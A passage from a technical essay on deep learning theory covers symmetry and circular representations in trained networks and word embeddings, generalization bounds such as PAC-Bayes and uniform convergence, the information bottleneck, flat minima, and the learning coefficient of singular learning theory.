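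A network that respects this symmetry should use waves in the exponent. In the ordinary order of the numbers, such a wave mixes many frequencies. Replacing a number with its negative moves it halfway around the circle of exponents, which either leaves the wave unchanged or reverses its sign. In the ordinary order, a wave that stays unchanged consists entirely of cosines, and one that reverses sign consists entirely of sines. Consistent with this, *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that networks that had learned addition often used a few dominant frequencies, while the weights of those that had learned multiplication often leaned toward either cosines or sines.

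More generally, mathematicians describe symmetries with groups. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the six ways to rearrange three cards. A representation assigns a matrix to each operation so that combining two operations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. It is irreducible if it cannot be split into smaller representations. For shifts around a circle, the irreducible representations are rotation matrices, whose entries are sines and cosines. The Gradient's *Shape, Symmetries, and Structure* explains that, for most symmetries that matter in machine learning, every linear map that respects the symmetry is built from irreducible representations. The result about MS = SM is one case of this.

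Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to combine the operations of several groups. As Morwani and colleagues summarize their account, a network turns the operations a and b into matrices R(a) and R(b), multiplies them, and gives the answer c the score

trace(R(a) R(b) R(c)⁻¹)

where the trace is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. For three cards, the most useful representation treats the rearrangements as rotations and reflections of a triangle. The right answer then scores 2, and wrong answers score 0 or −1. Morwani and colleagues extended their theorem to such tasks. For rearrangements of up to five objects, in a network with enough hidden units, the largest margin requires every unit to use a single irreducible representation.

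Dashiell Stander and colleagues disputed Chughtai and colleagues' account in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). They studied networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five or six objects and concluded that the units detect cosets, which are sets of related rearrangements. With five cards, for example, all the rearrangements that move the top card to the middle form one coset, and all those that move the middle card to the top form another. If a rearrangement from the first set is followed by one from the second, the top card ends up back on top. A network can work out the result by combining many facts like this.

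The same weights can fit both descriptions, because a list with a 1 for every rearrangement that moves a given card to the top, and a 0 for the rest, is a constant plus a combination of entries from the triangle representation. The dispute is about what the network does with those weights, and researchers have to intervene on the network to settle it because algebra alone is not enough.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Gavin McCracken and colleagues use cosets to argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of one method. When numbers wrap at a prime, there are no useful exact cosets, but there are approximate ones. The wave with k = 14 peaks near every eighth number, so it roughly sorts the numbers by their remainder after division by 8. Other frequencies sort them by their remainders after division by other numbers, and several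 remainders together can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. If this is right, clock and pizza networks use the same general method but implement it differently. This would not undermine the finding that the strength of attention determines whether a network uses the clock or the pizza.

### Why these frequencies

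Nanda and colleagues trained five networks that differed only in their random seeds, and the frequencies were different each time.

| Network | Frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main network | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

A second symmetry shows why the task cannot favor any one frequency over the others. Multiplying every number by the same amount m also preserves the addition table, because ma + mb = m(a + b). This relabeling changes one frequency into another, and since 113 is prime, some m turns any given frequency into any other. The inputs are arbitrary symbols, so nothing in them distinguishes the relabeled task from the original.

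The choice must therefore come from something that isn't symmetric, such as the random starting weights or the random selection of training examples. If each run uses a new random selection of training examples, every frequency should appear equally often over many runs, but five runs are too few to check this. Because the frequencies are symmetric, the only way to explain why a particular network uses 14 and not 15 is to trace how its training went, which is a causal explanation.

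### Months in a circle

Language models also represent some concepts as circles. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that found circles for the days of the week, the months and the colors of the color wheel. Representations of years and numbers instead lie along rippled curves. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark describe the curve for numbers as a helix, which circles around while moving forward.

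Karkada and colleagues trace these shapes to a symmetry in text. They begin with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that simple models learn for each word from how often pairs of words occur near each other. For two words i and j, the model compares how often they occur together, Pᵢⱼ, with how often they would do so by chance, PᵢPⱼ. The association between them is roughly

log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

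The embeddings come from the strongest patterns in the table of all these associations. In Wikipedia, the association between two months depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. The table for the months is therefore a circulant matrix, in which each row is the row above shifted one place to the right.

Suppose, for example, that a month's association with itself is 1 and that the association halves with each month of distance. The row for January is then

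1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32, 1/64, 1/32, 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2

To see what this matrix does to a wave, number the months m = 0 to 11 and give month m the value cos(30°km). The two months at a distance of d from month m have values that add up to

cos(30°k(m − d)) + cos(30°k(m + d)) = 2 cos(30°kd) × cos(30°km)

Every such pair contributes the original value times a number that does not depend on the month. Multiplying the matrix by the wave therefore returns the same wave, made stronger or weaker by a factor of

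λₖ = 1 + 2 × [cos(30°k)/2 + cos(60°k)/4 + cos(90°k)/8 + cos(120°k)/16 + cos(150°k)/32] + cos(180°k)/64

| Cycles per year (k) | Strength (λₖ) | Share of the variation between months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 44% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.42 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.36 | 8% |
| 6 | 0.33 | 4% |

The strongest pattern is a cosine and a sine that go through one cycle per year. Plotting the months by these two values gives

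(cos(30°m), sin(30°m))

which puts them in order around a circle. The faster waves add ripples in further dimensions. Years do not wrap around, so their main wave produces an open curve instead of a circle.

Symmetry guarantees that the patterns are waves, but not that the slowest wave is the strongest. Which wave is strongest depends on how the association changes with distance, which is a fact about what people write. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026), for example, extends the theory to other groups, including one that acts on the major and minor chords of Western music, and derives the circle of fifths, in which neighboring chords are seven semitones apart. In the ordinary order of the twelve notes, the circle of fifths is a fast wave, which can be the strongest if chords a fifth apart occur together more often than chords a semitone apart.

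### Taking the months out of the text

If the circle came only from the associations between the months, deleting those associations should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tried this with a table for 25,000 words from Wikipedia. They removed every association between one month and another and computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (The researchers left out May, which has other meanings.)

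Their explanation is that many other words depend on the time of year. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" more often near "August", so the months can be ordered by their associations with such words alone. Even a few strongly seasonal words restored the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not.

A simple model shows why the circle is so stable. In this model, each word is most common at one time of year and becomes less common away from that time, following the same pattern for every word. Averaged over the year, the association between two words then depends only on the distance between their peak times, so the table of associations for all the seasonal words is a circulant matrix. The strength of its main waves grows with the number of seasonal words, while removing the months changes at most 144 entries, so the removal hardly matters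 when there are enough seasonal words.

The intervention corrected the explanation but did not refute it. The relevant symmetry belongs to the seasonal vocabulary as a whole, and it has a causal basis, since the seasons affect what people write about. The algebra explains why a regular dependence on the time of year produces a circle, and the same explanation would apply to any other cycle. A follower of Saatsi can point out that the explanation shows how the shape would change if the statistics did, but the experiment also shows that the shape does not depend on the months' own statistics in the way one might have expected.

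Karkada and colleagues prove their results only for word embeddings. Large language models showed similar shapes, but they also adjust their representations to the context, which the theory doesn't cover. When a prompt made it clear that "May" was a month, the model's representations of the months became more circular from one layer to the next.

The circles in language models also have a different origin from those in Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which learned its circles in order to add and failed without them. Word embeddings contain a circle of months even though the models that learn them never do arithmetic. So finding such a circle in a language model is not evidence that the model uses it to work out which month comes five months after November. Feucht and colleagues (2026), whom Karkada and colleagues cite, report that the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts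 with ordinary base-10 addition, which suggests that it may not use the circle.

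## Whether bounds explain why networks generalize

The transformer that learned modular addition first memorized its training examples and only later learned a method that worked on other pairs. Image-recognition networks also have enough weights to memorize their examples, yet they usually do well on new images. Many mathematical accounts of this success rely on a bound, a proof that the error on new data is unlikely to exceed a certain amount. Such a proof might explain a network's success, predict it, or only certify it afterwards.

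### Networks that learn random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several networks on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, each labeled with one of ten classes, such as frog or truck. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again. The photographs no longer gave any clue to their labels, so the networks could only memorize the labels.

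| Network | Weights | New images after training on true labels | Training images with random labels | New images after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small version of Inception | 1,649,402 | 86% right | 100% right | 10% right |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76% | 99.8% | 10% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52% | 100% | 10% |

Guessing would also get 10% right. Memorizing random labels took only slightly longer than learning the true ones. A larger network fitted 95% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

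These results rule out the standard explanation of generalization, which starts from the fact that a classifier can fit its training examples by luck. With two possible labels, a classifier that guesses has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting 20 examples right. But if a learning method can choose from a million such classifiers, one of them may well fit all 20. A low training error is therefore better evidence that a classifier will generalize when the method had fewer classifiers to choose from.

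A class of classifiers has uniform convergence if, given enough examples, the training error is probably close to the true error for every classifier in the class at once, whatever the source of the data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes the theorem that a class has this property exactly when its capacity is finite. For two labels, capacity is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. A smaller capacity gives a stronger guarantee.

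The networks in the table can fit almost any labels for 50,000 photographs, so their capacity is too large for a useful guarantee. The same training method also reached weights that fit random labels, so a defender of the standard explanation cannot say that training only reaches a small, simple part of the class.

The other standard explanation is regularization, which means giving up some fit to the training data for the sake of simplicity. When Zhang and colleagues switched off weight decay and random cropping of the images, the Inception network still generalized well, and its accuracy on new images fell only from 89% to 86%.

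Capacity alone cannot explain why a network generalizes when trained on true labels, since the same network has the same capacity when it is trained on random labels and fails to generalize. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) found no satisfactory explanation. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that decades-old theorems already provide one.

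### A bound that counts bits

The simplest of these theorems covers any list of hypotheses, where a hypothesis is a complete rule for turning inputs into answers, such as a network with fixed weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis h on the list satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n]

- R(h) is the true error, the share of new examples from the same source that h gets wrong.
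- R̂(h) is the training error, the share of training examples that h gets wrong.
- n is the number of training examples, which must be independent of one another.
- P(h) is the prior, a weight that someone gives to h before seeing the examples. The weights of all the hypotheses add up to at most 1.
- δ is the chance that the guarantee fails because the training examples happened to be misleading.

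For any one hypothesis h chosen in advance, the chance that its true error exceeds its training error by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). The proof sets t separately for each hypothesis so that this limit equals δ × P(h). The limits for all the hypotheses add up to at most δ, so the guarantee covers whichever one training selects. Solving for t gives the square root in the bound.

If every hypothesis gets the same prior, the formula becomes the textbook bound for a finite class, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out. Wilson instead favors a prior that halves with each extra bit needed to describe the hypothesis. A solution that compresses to b bits then has ln 1/P(h) = 0.693b. For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound allows these gaps between training error and true error:

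| Solution | Bits | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Highly compressible | 5,000 | 0.19 |
| Less compressible | 50,000 | 0.59 |
| Fits random labels | at least about 166,000 | 1.07 |
| Barely compressible | 1,000,000 | 2.63 |
| Small Inception, with 32 bits per weight | 52.8 million | 19 |

An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bounds in the last three rows guarantee nothing. To get any guarantee for the Inception network, researchers would have to compress it to less than a tenth of a bit per weight.

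The third row shows how the bound distinguishes true labels from random ones. A random choice among ten labels carries 3.3 bits, and no code chosen in advance can shorten 50,000 such choices except by luck. A network that fits them all must therefore have a long description, while one that fits the true labels may have a short one.

Researchers have to choose the prior before they see the data. If they could choose it after training, they could assign the trained network a prior probability of 1 and prove a generalization gap of at most about 0.005, even for a network that had memorized random labels.

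### Many solutions at once

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this idea from a single solution to a distribution Q over solutions. They replace ln 1/P(h) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and the prior, which measures how far Q departs from the prior. Suppose 2²⁰⁰⁰ settings of the weights work equally well, and each takes 5,000 bits to describe. Specifying the whole group instead of one setting takes only 3,000 bits. Apart from small correction terms, the gap falls from 0.19 to 0.14, and the guarantee now covers the average error of the group. How many neighboring settings work equally well depends on the geometry of the loss landscape.

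These bounds can be fairly tight. Wilson reports that Sanae Lotfi and colleagues proved in 2022 that a network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with at least 95% confidence. Guessing would give an error of 90%.

A further problem with language models is that their loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability close to zero. One remedy is to mix each prediction with a small amount of uniform guessing. If a tenth of the probability is spread evenly over 50,000 tokens, the loss can't exceed about 13.1, and the gap in the formula is multiplied by roughly that number.

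The other problem is that neighboring tokens are not independent. If they were, the gap for a model with a billion 4-bit weights trained on a trillion tokens would be about 0.5, which is small compared with the loss of 10.8 from guessing. But if only whole documents count as independent and there are a billion of them, the gap is about 15, which is larger than the loss from guessing, so the guarantee is useless.

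Wilson reports that Lotfi, Marc Finzi and their colleagues adapted the theorems to both problems and obtained meaningful guarantees for models with billions of weights. Some of the guarantees get stronger as models grow. All of them concern how well a model predicts more text from the same source, not whether what it writes is true. Wilson also notes that many language models are not overparameterized, so their success is less puzzling in this respect than the success of the networks Zhang and colleagues studied.

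### Fitting noise without harm

Wilson proposes using models that can represent almost anything but favor simple solutions. His example is a polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵⁰ and a penalty that grows with the power of x. It fits a straight line when the data lie on one and uses the higher powers only when the data require them. He calls this preference a soft inductive bias because it makes complex solutions less likely without excluding them. He applies the idea to three phenomena that many researchers consider mysterious.

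The first is benign overfitting, in which a model fits its training data perfectly, including the noise, and still does well on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer to call it benign interpolation, since "overfitting" usually implies bad results. A small linear model shows how it can happen. Suppose there are 100 training examples in which x is 1 or −1 and the answer is 2x plus some noise. The model has one general weight w, which multiplies x, and 100 special weights, each of which adds to the answer for just one training example. Many settings fit the data perfectly. The one with the smallest sum of squared weights has

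w = (sum of x times the answer) / 101

This is about 1.98 if the noise roughly averages out. The special weights fit the noise but have no effect on new examples, so the model correctly predicts about 2x for them. If the answers are pure noise instead, w is close to zero and the special weights memorize everything. This model reproduces the main result of Zhang and colleagues' experiment. They also note that gradient descent on linear models finds small weights like these.

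Wilson says that the bounds above also describe benign overfitting. They distinguish clean labels from random ones, but they do much worse with a mixture of the two. Suppose there are two possible labels and a random 10% of 50,000 training labels are wrong. A network that fits all the training labels needs about 23,000 bits just to encode the mistakes, so its error bound can't be lower than about 40%. Its actual error on new labels with the same amount of noise might be close to 10%. More data would not help, because the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of examples.

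### More weights, simpler solutions

The second phenomenon is the success of overparameterization. Wilson argues that the number of weights is a poor measure of complexity. Sterkenburg and colleagues give an extreme example, the family of curves sin(αx), which has only one adjustable number, α, but infinite capacity, because a fast enough wave can match any labels on suitably placed points. By contrast, Wilson's polynomial has 151 adjustable numbers but is still biased toward a straight line.

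He also cites evidence that large networks often compress to fewer bits in total after training than smaller networks do. If so, adding weights can improve both terms of the bound by lowering the training error and shortening the description. Why larger networks are more compressible is, in his words, "a fascinating open question".

The third phenomenon is double descent. As a model gets larger, its error on new data often falls, then rises until the model is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then falls again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues made this famous in 2019, although Wilson traces it to physicists' work from 1989.

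A single noisy example shows why the peak occurs. Suppose the correct output is always 0, but noise has changed it to 0.5 for an example whose input is 0.1. A model with one weight must set it to 5 to fit this example, so its prediction will be off by 5 when the input is 1. If we add two more inputs, both 0.5 for this example, each with its own weight, the smallest weights that fit are about 0.10, 0.49 and 0.49. With these weights, the prediction for any new example with inputs between −1 and 1 is off by at most 1.1. At the peak, only one setting of the weights fits the noise, even if it requires large weights, but a model with more weights can fit the noise using small ones.

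This explains the second descent well in linear models. For deep networks, the evidence is that PAC-Bayes bounds follow the same curve, because larger networks beyond the peak fit equally well and compress better. The bounds are therefore useful for prediction, but by Batterman and Rice's standard, the linear model cannot by itself explain double descent in deep networks.

### When every classifier is good but the bound fails

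Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, gave examples of overparameterized linear classifiers and neural networks for which gradient descent produces only classifiers with a true error below some small ε. Even for this small set of classifiers, the best possible two-sided uniform convergence bound, which limits the difference between training error and true error in both directions, is larger than 1 − ε.

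For example, suppose mirrored photographs are as common as ordinary ones, and a training method produces classifiers that are right about every picture except the mirror images of their own training pictures. Each classifier has a true error of almost zero, because a new picture is almost never one of those mirror images. But for any training set, the classifier that the method would have produced from the mirrored pictures is wrong about every picture in the set. Uniform convergence has to cover this classifier too, so it must allow for a gap of almost 100 percentage points between error on the training set and true error.

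A one-sided bound would ignore this case, because it only has to rule out classifiers that look better than they are. But to know that the method produces no such classifiers, someone would already have to know that every classifier it produces is good, which the bound was supposed to explain.

The bit-counting bound also fails for these imaginary classifiers. Describing one exactly means describing 50,000 mirrored pictures, and any guarantee would require doing so in fewer than 3 bits per picture. Researchers could instead prove a bound for a simpler classifier that doesn't make those mistakes. Some of the PAC-Bayes results that Wilson cites similarly cover a compressed version of the network. He replies that compressed versions often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that the newer bounds for language models do not need this substitution. But a guarantee for a compressed network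 does not fully explain the performance of the original.

Nagarajan and Kolter's result concerns particular settings. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) adds that uniform convergence might still work for gradient descent with explicit regularization, such as weight decay.

### Why training finds compressible solutions

To calculate Wilson's bound, a researcher trains a network by any method, measures its training error and file size, and puts both into the formula. The bound applies however the network was trained, so it can't explain why training produced a compressible solution rather than one of the many others that fit the data.

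The true error does not depend on the length of the description in the way Saatsi's view of explanation would require, because a short description is enough for a small gap between training error and true error but not necessary. Suppose someone takes a network that compresses to 5,000 bits and changes it to give arbitrary answers for 300,000 pictures of random static. The new network needs about a million bits, so the bound guarantees nothing, but its true error is the same because such pictures never come up.

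The theorem does explain the narrower fact that networks with short descriptions and low training error almost never do badly on new examples from the same source. This explanation fits Lange's account fairly well, although the mathematics makes exceptions rare rather than impossible, as with the perceptron threshold.

Sterkenburg and colleagues think that appeals to simplicity leave an "explanatory gap". The classical theorem connects generalization with the simplicity of a whole hypothesis class. Newer explanations depend on the simplicity of the single solution that training selects, and the length of that solution's description depends on the language used. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that PAC-Bayes bounds apply to individual solutions, but point out that the bounds are tight only if something simple under the prior can fit the data.

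Wilson argues that the choice of language matters little because a program that translates between two languages would take up a few kilobytes at most, compared with terabytes of data. That is reasonable for a large language model. For CIFAR-10, though, a 1-kilobyte translator would raise the bound on the gap for a 5,000-bit solution from 0.19 to 0.30, and a 10-kilobyte one would raise it to 0.77.

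The objection weakens the explanation more than the guarantee. Once researchers have fixed a language and trained a network, they can measure how far the network compresses without assuming that the world is simple. They need an assumption about the data only to explain why networks regularly find short solutions that fit.

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several such assumptions. One is that the world is simple, which they find too general to explain much. Another is that people collect and organize data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. A third kind of assumption is specific to each domain. For example, Batterman and Woodward argue that natural images have particular statistical patterns that deep networks are good at exploiting. On this view, the success of image networks depends on facts about images. This fits the random-label experiment, in which only the labels changed.

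Evidence is mixed on how widely a preference for simplicity helps. Wilson cites work by Micah Goldblum and colleagues in which even networks designed for images had a bias suited to tabular data. But Damien Teney and colleagues found that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks was close to ideal for classifying images and inadequate for some other tasks, including learning from tabular data.

### The information bottleneck

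The information bottleneck theory did offer an account of what happens during training. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby proposed in 2017 that deep networks learn in two phases. First, the layers store more and more information about the input, and the predictions improve. Then the layers discard information that doesn't help predict the answer. This second phase, called compression, was supposed to explain why the networks don't overfit.

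In 2022 Tim Räz connected the information bottleneck with Salmon's early account of explanation, in which cases are sorted into groups so that no further relevant fact would change the probability of the outcome within a group. Räz showed that such groupings correspond to a summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to the outcome and nothing else, and the information bottleneck is a more flexible version of this summary. Buijsman presents the theory as an explanation by constraint, because every learning method faces a trade-off between compression and prediction. He also concludes that deep networks would have overfit much more without the compression phase.

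Andrew Saxe and colleagues published evidence against that conclusion in 2018. They found that compression depended mainly on the type of unit. Networks with tanh units, whose outputs level off at −1 and 1, went through a compression phase, but networks with ReLU units generally did not. Some networks generalized well without compressing, and others compressed without generalizing well.

The difference comes partly from how researchers measure information. They usually sort each unit's outputs into bins and count outputs in the same bin as identical. Suppose a unit receives one of four equally likely inputs, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and each bin is 0.1 wide.

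| Unit | Weight | Outputs | Measured information |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 1 | 0.20, 0.38, 0.54, 0.66 | 2 bits |
| tanh | 10 | 0.96, 0.9993, 0.99999, 0.9999998 | 0 bits |
| ReLU | 1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 2 bits |
| ReLU | 10 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2 bits |

As the weight grows, all four tanh outputs end up in the top bin, so the measured information falls to zero. But the outputs still differ, and the unit is no better at discarding irrelevant details.

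Saxe and colleagues found that networks discard information about irrelevant parts of the input while learning to fit the data, not in a separate phase afterwards. So the trade-off may constrain every learning method, as Buijsman says, but that doesn't support his claim about what would have happened without a second phase. The findings don't affect Wilson's bounds, which depend on how far a network's description can be compressed, not on how much information its layers keep about each input.

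## Whether the geometry of solutions explains generalization

The tossed-sticks example comes from the philosopher Peter Lipton. More sticks are nearly horizontal than nearly vertical because a stick has more ways to be horizontal. If all directions are equally likely, half of the sticks lie within 30 degrees of horizontal and only 13% within 30 degrees of vertical. But Lange suspects that the explanation may lie in how the sticks are thrown. If every stick instead turned end over end around a horizontal axis, a third would be within 30 degrees of horizontal and another third within 30 degrees of vertical.

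A similar argument might explain why trained networks generalize. A large network can fit its training examples with many settings of its weights. If the settings that also work on new examples take up far more room than those that don't, training will probably end at one that works, even if it isn't biased toward them. Researchers call this the volume hypothesis. The hypothesis could also explain why training finds the compressible solutions that Wilson's bounds require, if those solutions take up the most room. But gradient descent may not sample the settings evenly, which is the same doubt Lange raises about the throw. According to *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), many researchers believe that gradient descent itself favors solutions that generalize well.

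### Flat minima and rescaled weights

The idea that geometry matters is older than the volume hypothesis. A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely change the loss. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) describes the view that solutions that generalize well lie in flat regions, while those that generalize poorly lie in sharp ones. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued for flat minima in 1997, partly because a flat solution still works after its weights are rounded, so it has a short description. In 2016, Nitish Keskar and colleagues used the same idea to explain why training on small batches of examples often generalizes better than training on large ones.

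In 2017, Laurent Dinh and colleagues showed that sharpness can change while a network's behavior stays the same. In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The effect on sharpness is easy to calculate for a linear network with output abx, where a and b are the weights. Suppose the correct output is x and the average of x² is 1. Any weights with ab = 1 then give zero error, and the sharpness there is a² + b².

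| a | b | Output | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | x | 100 |
| 100 | 0.01 | x | 10,000 |

The three networks give the same answer to every input, so they generalize equally well. Sharpness alone therefore cannot make a network generalize badly.

Defenders of flatness can reply that training rarely produces such lopsided weights. In the two-weight network, gradient descent with very small steps changes a² and b² at the same rate, so positive weights that start small end up nearly equal, and equal weights give the flattest solution. Larger steps also exclude the lopsided solutions, because those solutions are too sharp. With a step size of 0.05, training cannot settle where the sharpness is above 40.

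Researchers can also measure sharpness by changing each weight in proportion to its size. Raising both weights by 1% raises the output by about 2% in all three networks, so they are equally sharp by a measure of this type. Jungmin Kwon and colleagues introduced such a measure, called adaptive sharpness, in 2021.

Tests of these measures have had mixed results. Yiding Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and compared over 40 possible predictors of generalization. Measures of sharpness were among the best. Pierre Foret and colleagues then improved accuracy with a training method that seeks out flat regions. But when Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) studied more modern networks, mostly transformers, even adaptive sharpness did not correlate well with generalization. It correlated instead with training settings such as the step size, and in several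 cases sharper solutions did better on unfamiliar kinds of data.

If the step size affects both sharpness and generalization, the two can be correlated without either affecting the other, like a barometer reading and a storm. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) accordingly describes the causal relevance of sharpness as still under debate.

### The learning coefficient

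Sharpness concerns only the steepest direction around a solution, whereas volume depends on every direction. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how quickly the volume of good settings shrinks as the standard for "good" gets stricter. Let V(ε) be the volume of the settings whose loss is within ε of the best possible. For small ε, and apart from a factor that changes much more slowly,

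V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. If it is low, plenty of room remains even when ε is tiny.

Two losses, with x and y between −1 and 1, show the difference. The loss x² + y² is a bowl with its minimum at a single point. The loss x²y² is zero wherever x or y is zero, so its minima form a cross. Apart from a factor of one half, x²y² is also the loss of the two-weight network when the correct output is always 0.

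Let ε be 0.0001. The bowl's loss is below this limit inside a circle of radius 0.01, which has an area of about 0.0003. For the cross, xy has to lie between −0.01 and 0.01, which gives an area of

4 × 0.01 × (1 + ln 100) ≈ 0.22

| ε | Area for x² + y² | Area for x²y² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 1.32 | 42 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.22 | 710 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000031 | 0.032 | 10,000 |

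The bowl has λ = 1 and the cross has λ = 1/2. A bowl with d weights always has λ = d/2, because its width in each direction is proportional to √ε. Neural networks usually have a lower λ than a bowl with as many weights, because their weights can be changed together in many ways that don't affect their outputs. Dinh and colleagues' objection does not apply to λ, since all three rescaled networks have λ = 1/2 even though their sharpness ranges from 2 to 10,000.

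The learning coefficient matters most for Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one setting of the weights. It begins with a prior probability for every setting, then raises the probability of those that predict the examples well. How much probability a region of settings ends up with depends on its free energy, which is roughly

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

where n is the number of examples and L is the lowest average loss in the region. The lower the free energy, the higher the probability. The term λ ln n arises because, after n examples, only settings within about 1/n of the region's lowest loss still count, and their volume is proportional to n^(−λ).

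This formula describes a trade-off between low loss and low λ. Suppose region A has a loss 0.001 lower than region B, but A has λ = 100 and B has λ = 50. With 100,000 examples, A gains 100 from its better fit and loses 576 from its higher λ, so nearly all the probability goes to B. With a million examples, A gains 1,000 and loses only 691, so nearly all the probability goes to A. Watanabe also proved that if some setting is exactly right, a Bayesian learner's average excess loss on new data is approximately λ/n, so λ does explain generalization for such a learner.

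λ describes how volume scales as ε approaches zero, so a low λ does not guarantee a large volume at the level of loss that a real network reaches. For example, the shallow bowl 0.0001 × (x² + y²) has a higher λ than the cross, but at ε = 0.0001 it covers an area of 3.14, which is 14 times the area of the cross. The cross covers more area than the bowl only at a much smaller ε.

### Measurements in language models

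Nobody can calculate V(ε) for a language model, so researchers estimate a local learning coefficient, λ, around the weights that training found. In 2023, Edmund Lau and colleagues published a method that uses a form of Langevin sampling. It starts from those weights and repeatedly adjusts them using the gradient, random noise and a pull back toward the start. If the loss stays low on average as the weights change, the estimate of λ is low. *MCMC* (2025) explains that gradient descent looks for one point with a low loss, whereas Langevin sampling draws settings from a probability distribution.

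In work first released in 2024, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked this estimate while a small transformer learned to predict text. It leveled off at several points, which separated stages in which the model learned different things, such as common word pairs, longer phrases, and copying from earlier in the text. In 2025, Einar Urdshals and colleagues measured the learning coefficient in Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes, and compared it with how far they could compress the models. The two were closely related, and for some compression methods the relationship was nearly linear.

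Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose (2025) estimated volume more directly, by measuring how far the weights can move in random directions before a network's behavior changes. The volume around a language model's weights shrank during training, and it was smaller for overfitted networks than for networks that generalized well.

These results are good evidence that the volume of low-loss weights around a solution tracks the complexity of what the model has learned, and they connect the learning coefficient to Wilson's bounds. But the estimates depend on the sampler's settings, such as how strongly it is pulled toward its starting point. They also describe the region around a solution that training has already reached, so they do not show that training reached it because it had a larger low-loss volume around it.

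### Why good solutions might have more room

The volume hypothesis needs a reason why weight settings that generalize should take up more volume than those that don't. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, give one for ReLU networks, building on a proof by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues for networks whose weights can take only a limited number of values.

Suppose a large network contains a small one that can do the task. The large network has 10 layers of 1,000 units and roughly 10 million weights, while the small one uses 10 units per layer. Each of those 10 units must respond to the others as it did in the small network and take no input from the 990 extra units in the preceding layer. This fixes about 1,000 incoming weights per unit, or 100,000 in the whole network. The output must also take no input from the extra units. The other 99% of the weights can take any value because they only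 affect the extra units, which don't affect the output.

A function that needs a large part of the network leaves much less freedom in choosing the weights. The next step is to show that, with enough examples, the good settings fill more of the space than the bad ones that still fit. If settings that compute the right function fill a fraction p of the space, they all fit the examples. A setting with a true error above t fits n independent examples with a probability of at most (1 − t)ⁿ, so the surviving bad settings fill no more than that fraction of the space on average. If p is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, n is 50,000 and t is 1.5%, the good settings fill more than 10²⁷ times as much space as the surviving bad ones. The binary perceptron jumps to perfect answers for a similar reason, when the bad settings that still fit become rarer than the good ones.

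Continuous weights make the proof harder, because a weight that has to equal exactly zero leaves no volume at all. Madhow and Wang therefore let each weight vary a little and work out how much variation the small network can tolerate. If the small network has width w and depth d, and the large one has width W and depth D, they prove that a random setting that fits the examples has an error of at most about

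wdWD / n

leaving out constants and logarithms. For the network above, with a small network of depth 2, this is 200,000 divided by the number of examples. The guarantee is weak for small datasets, but it is far better than one that depends on all 10 million weights.

Madhow and Wang also allow some training labels to be wrong. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, their bound is about that share times W, again leaving out logarithms. With 1,000 units per layer and 1% wrong labels, the bound is 10, which guarantees nothing.

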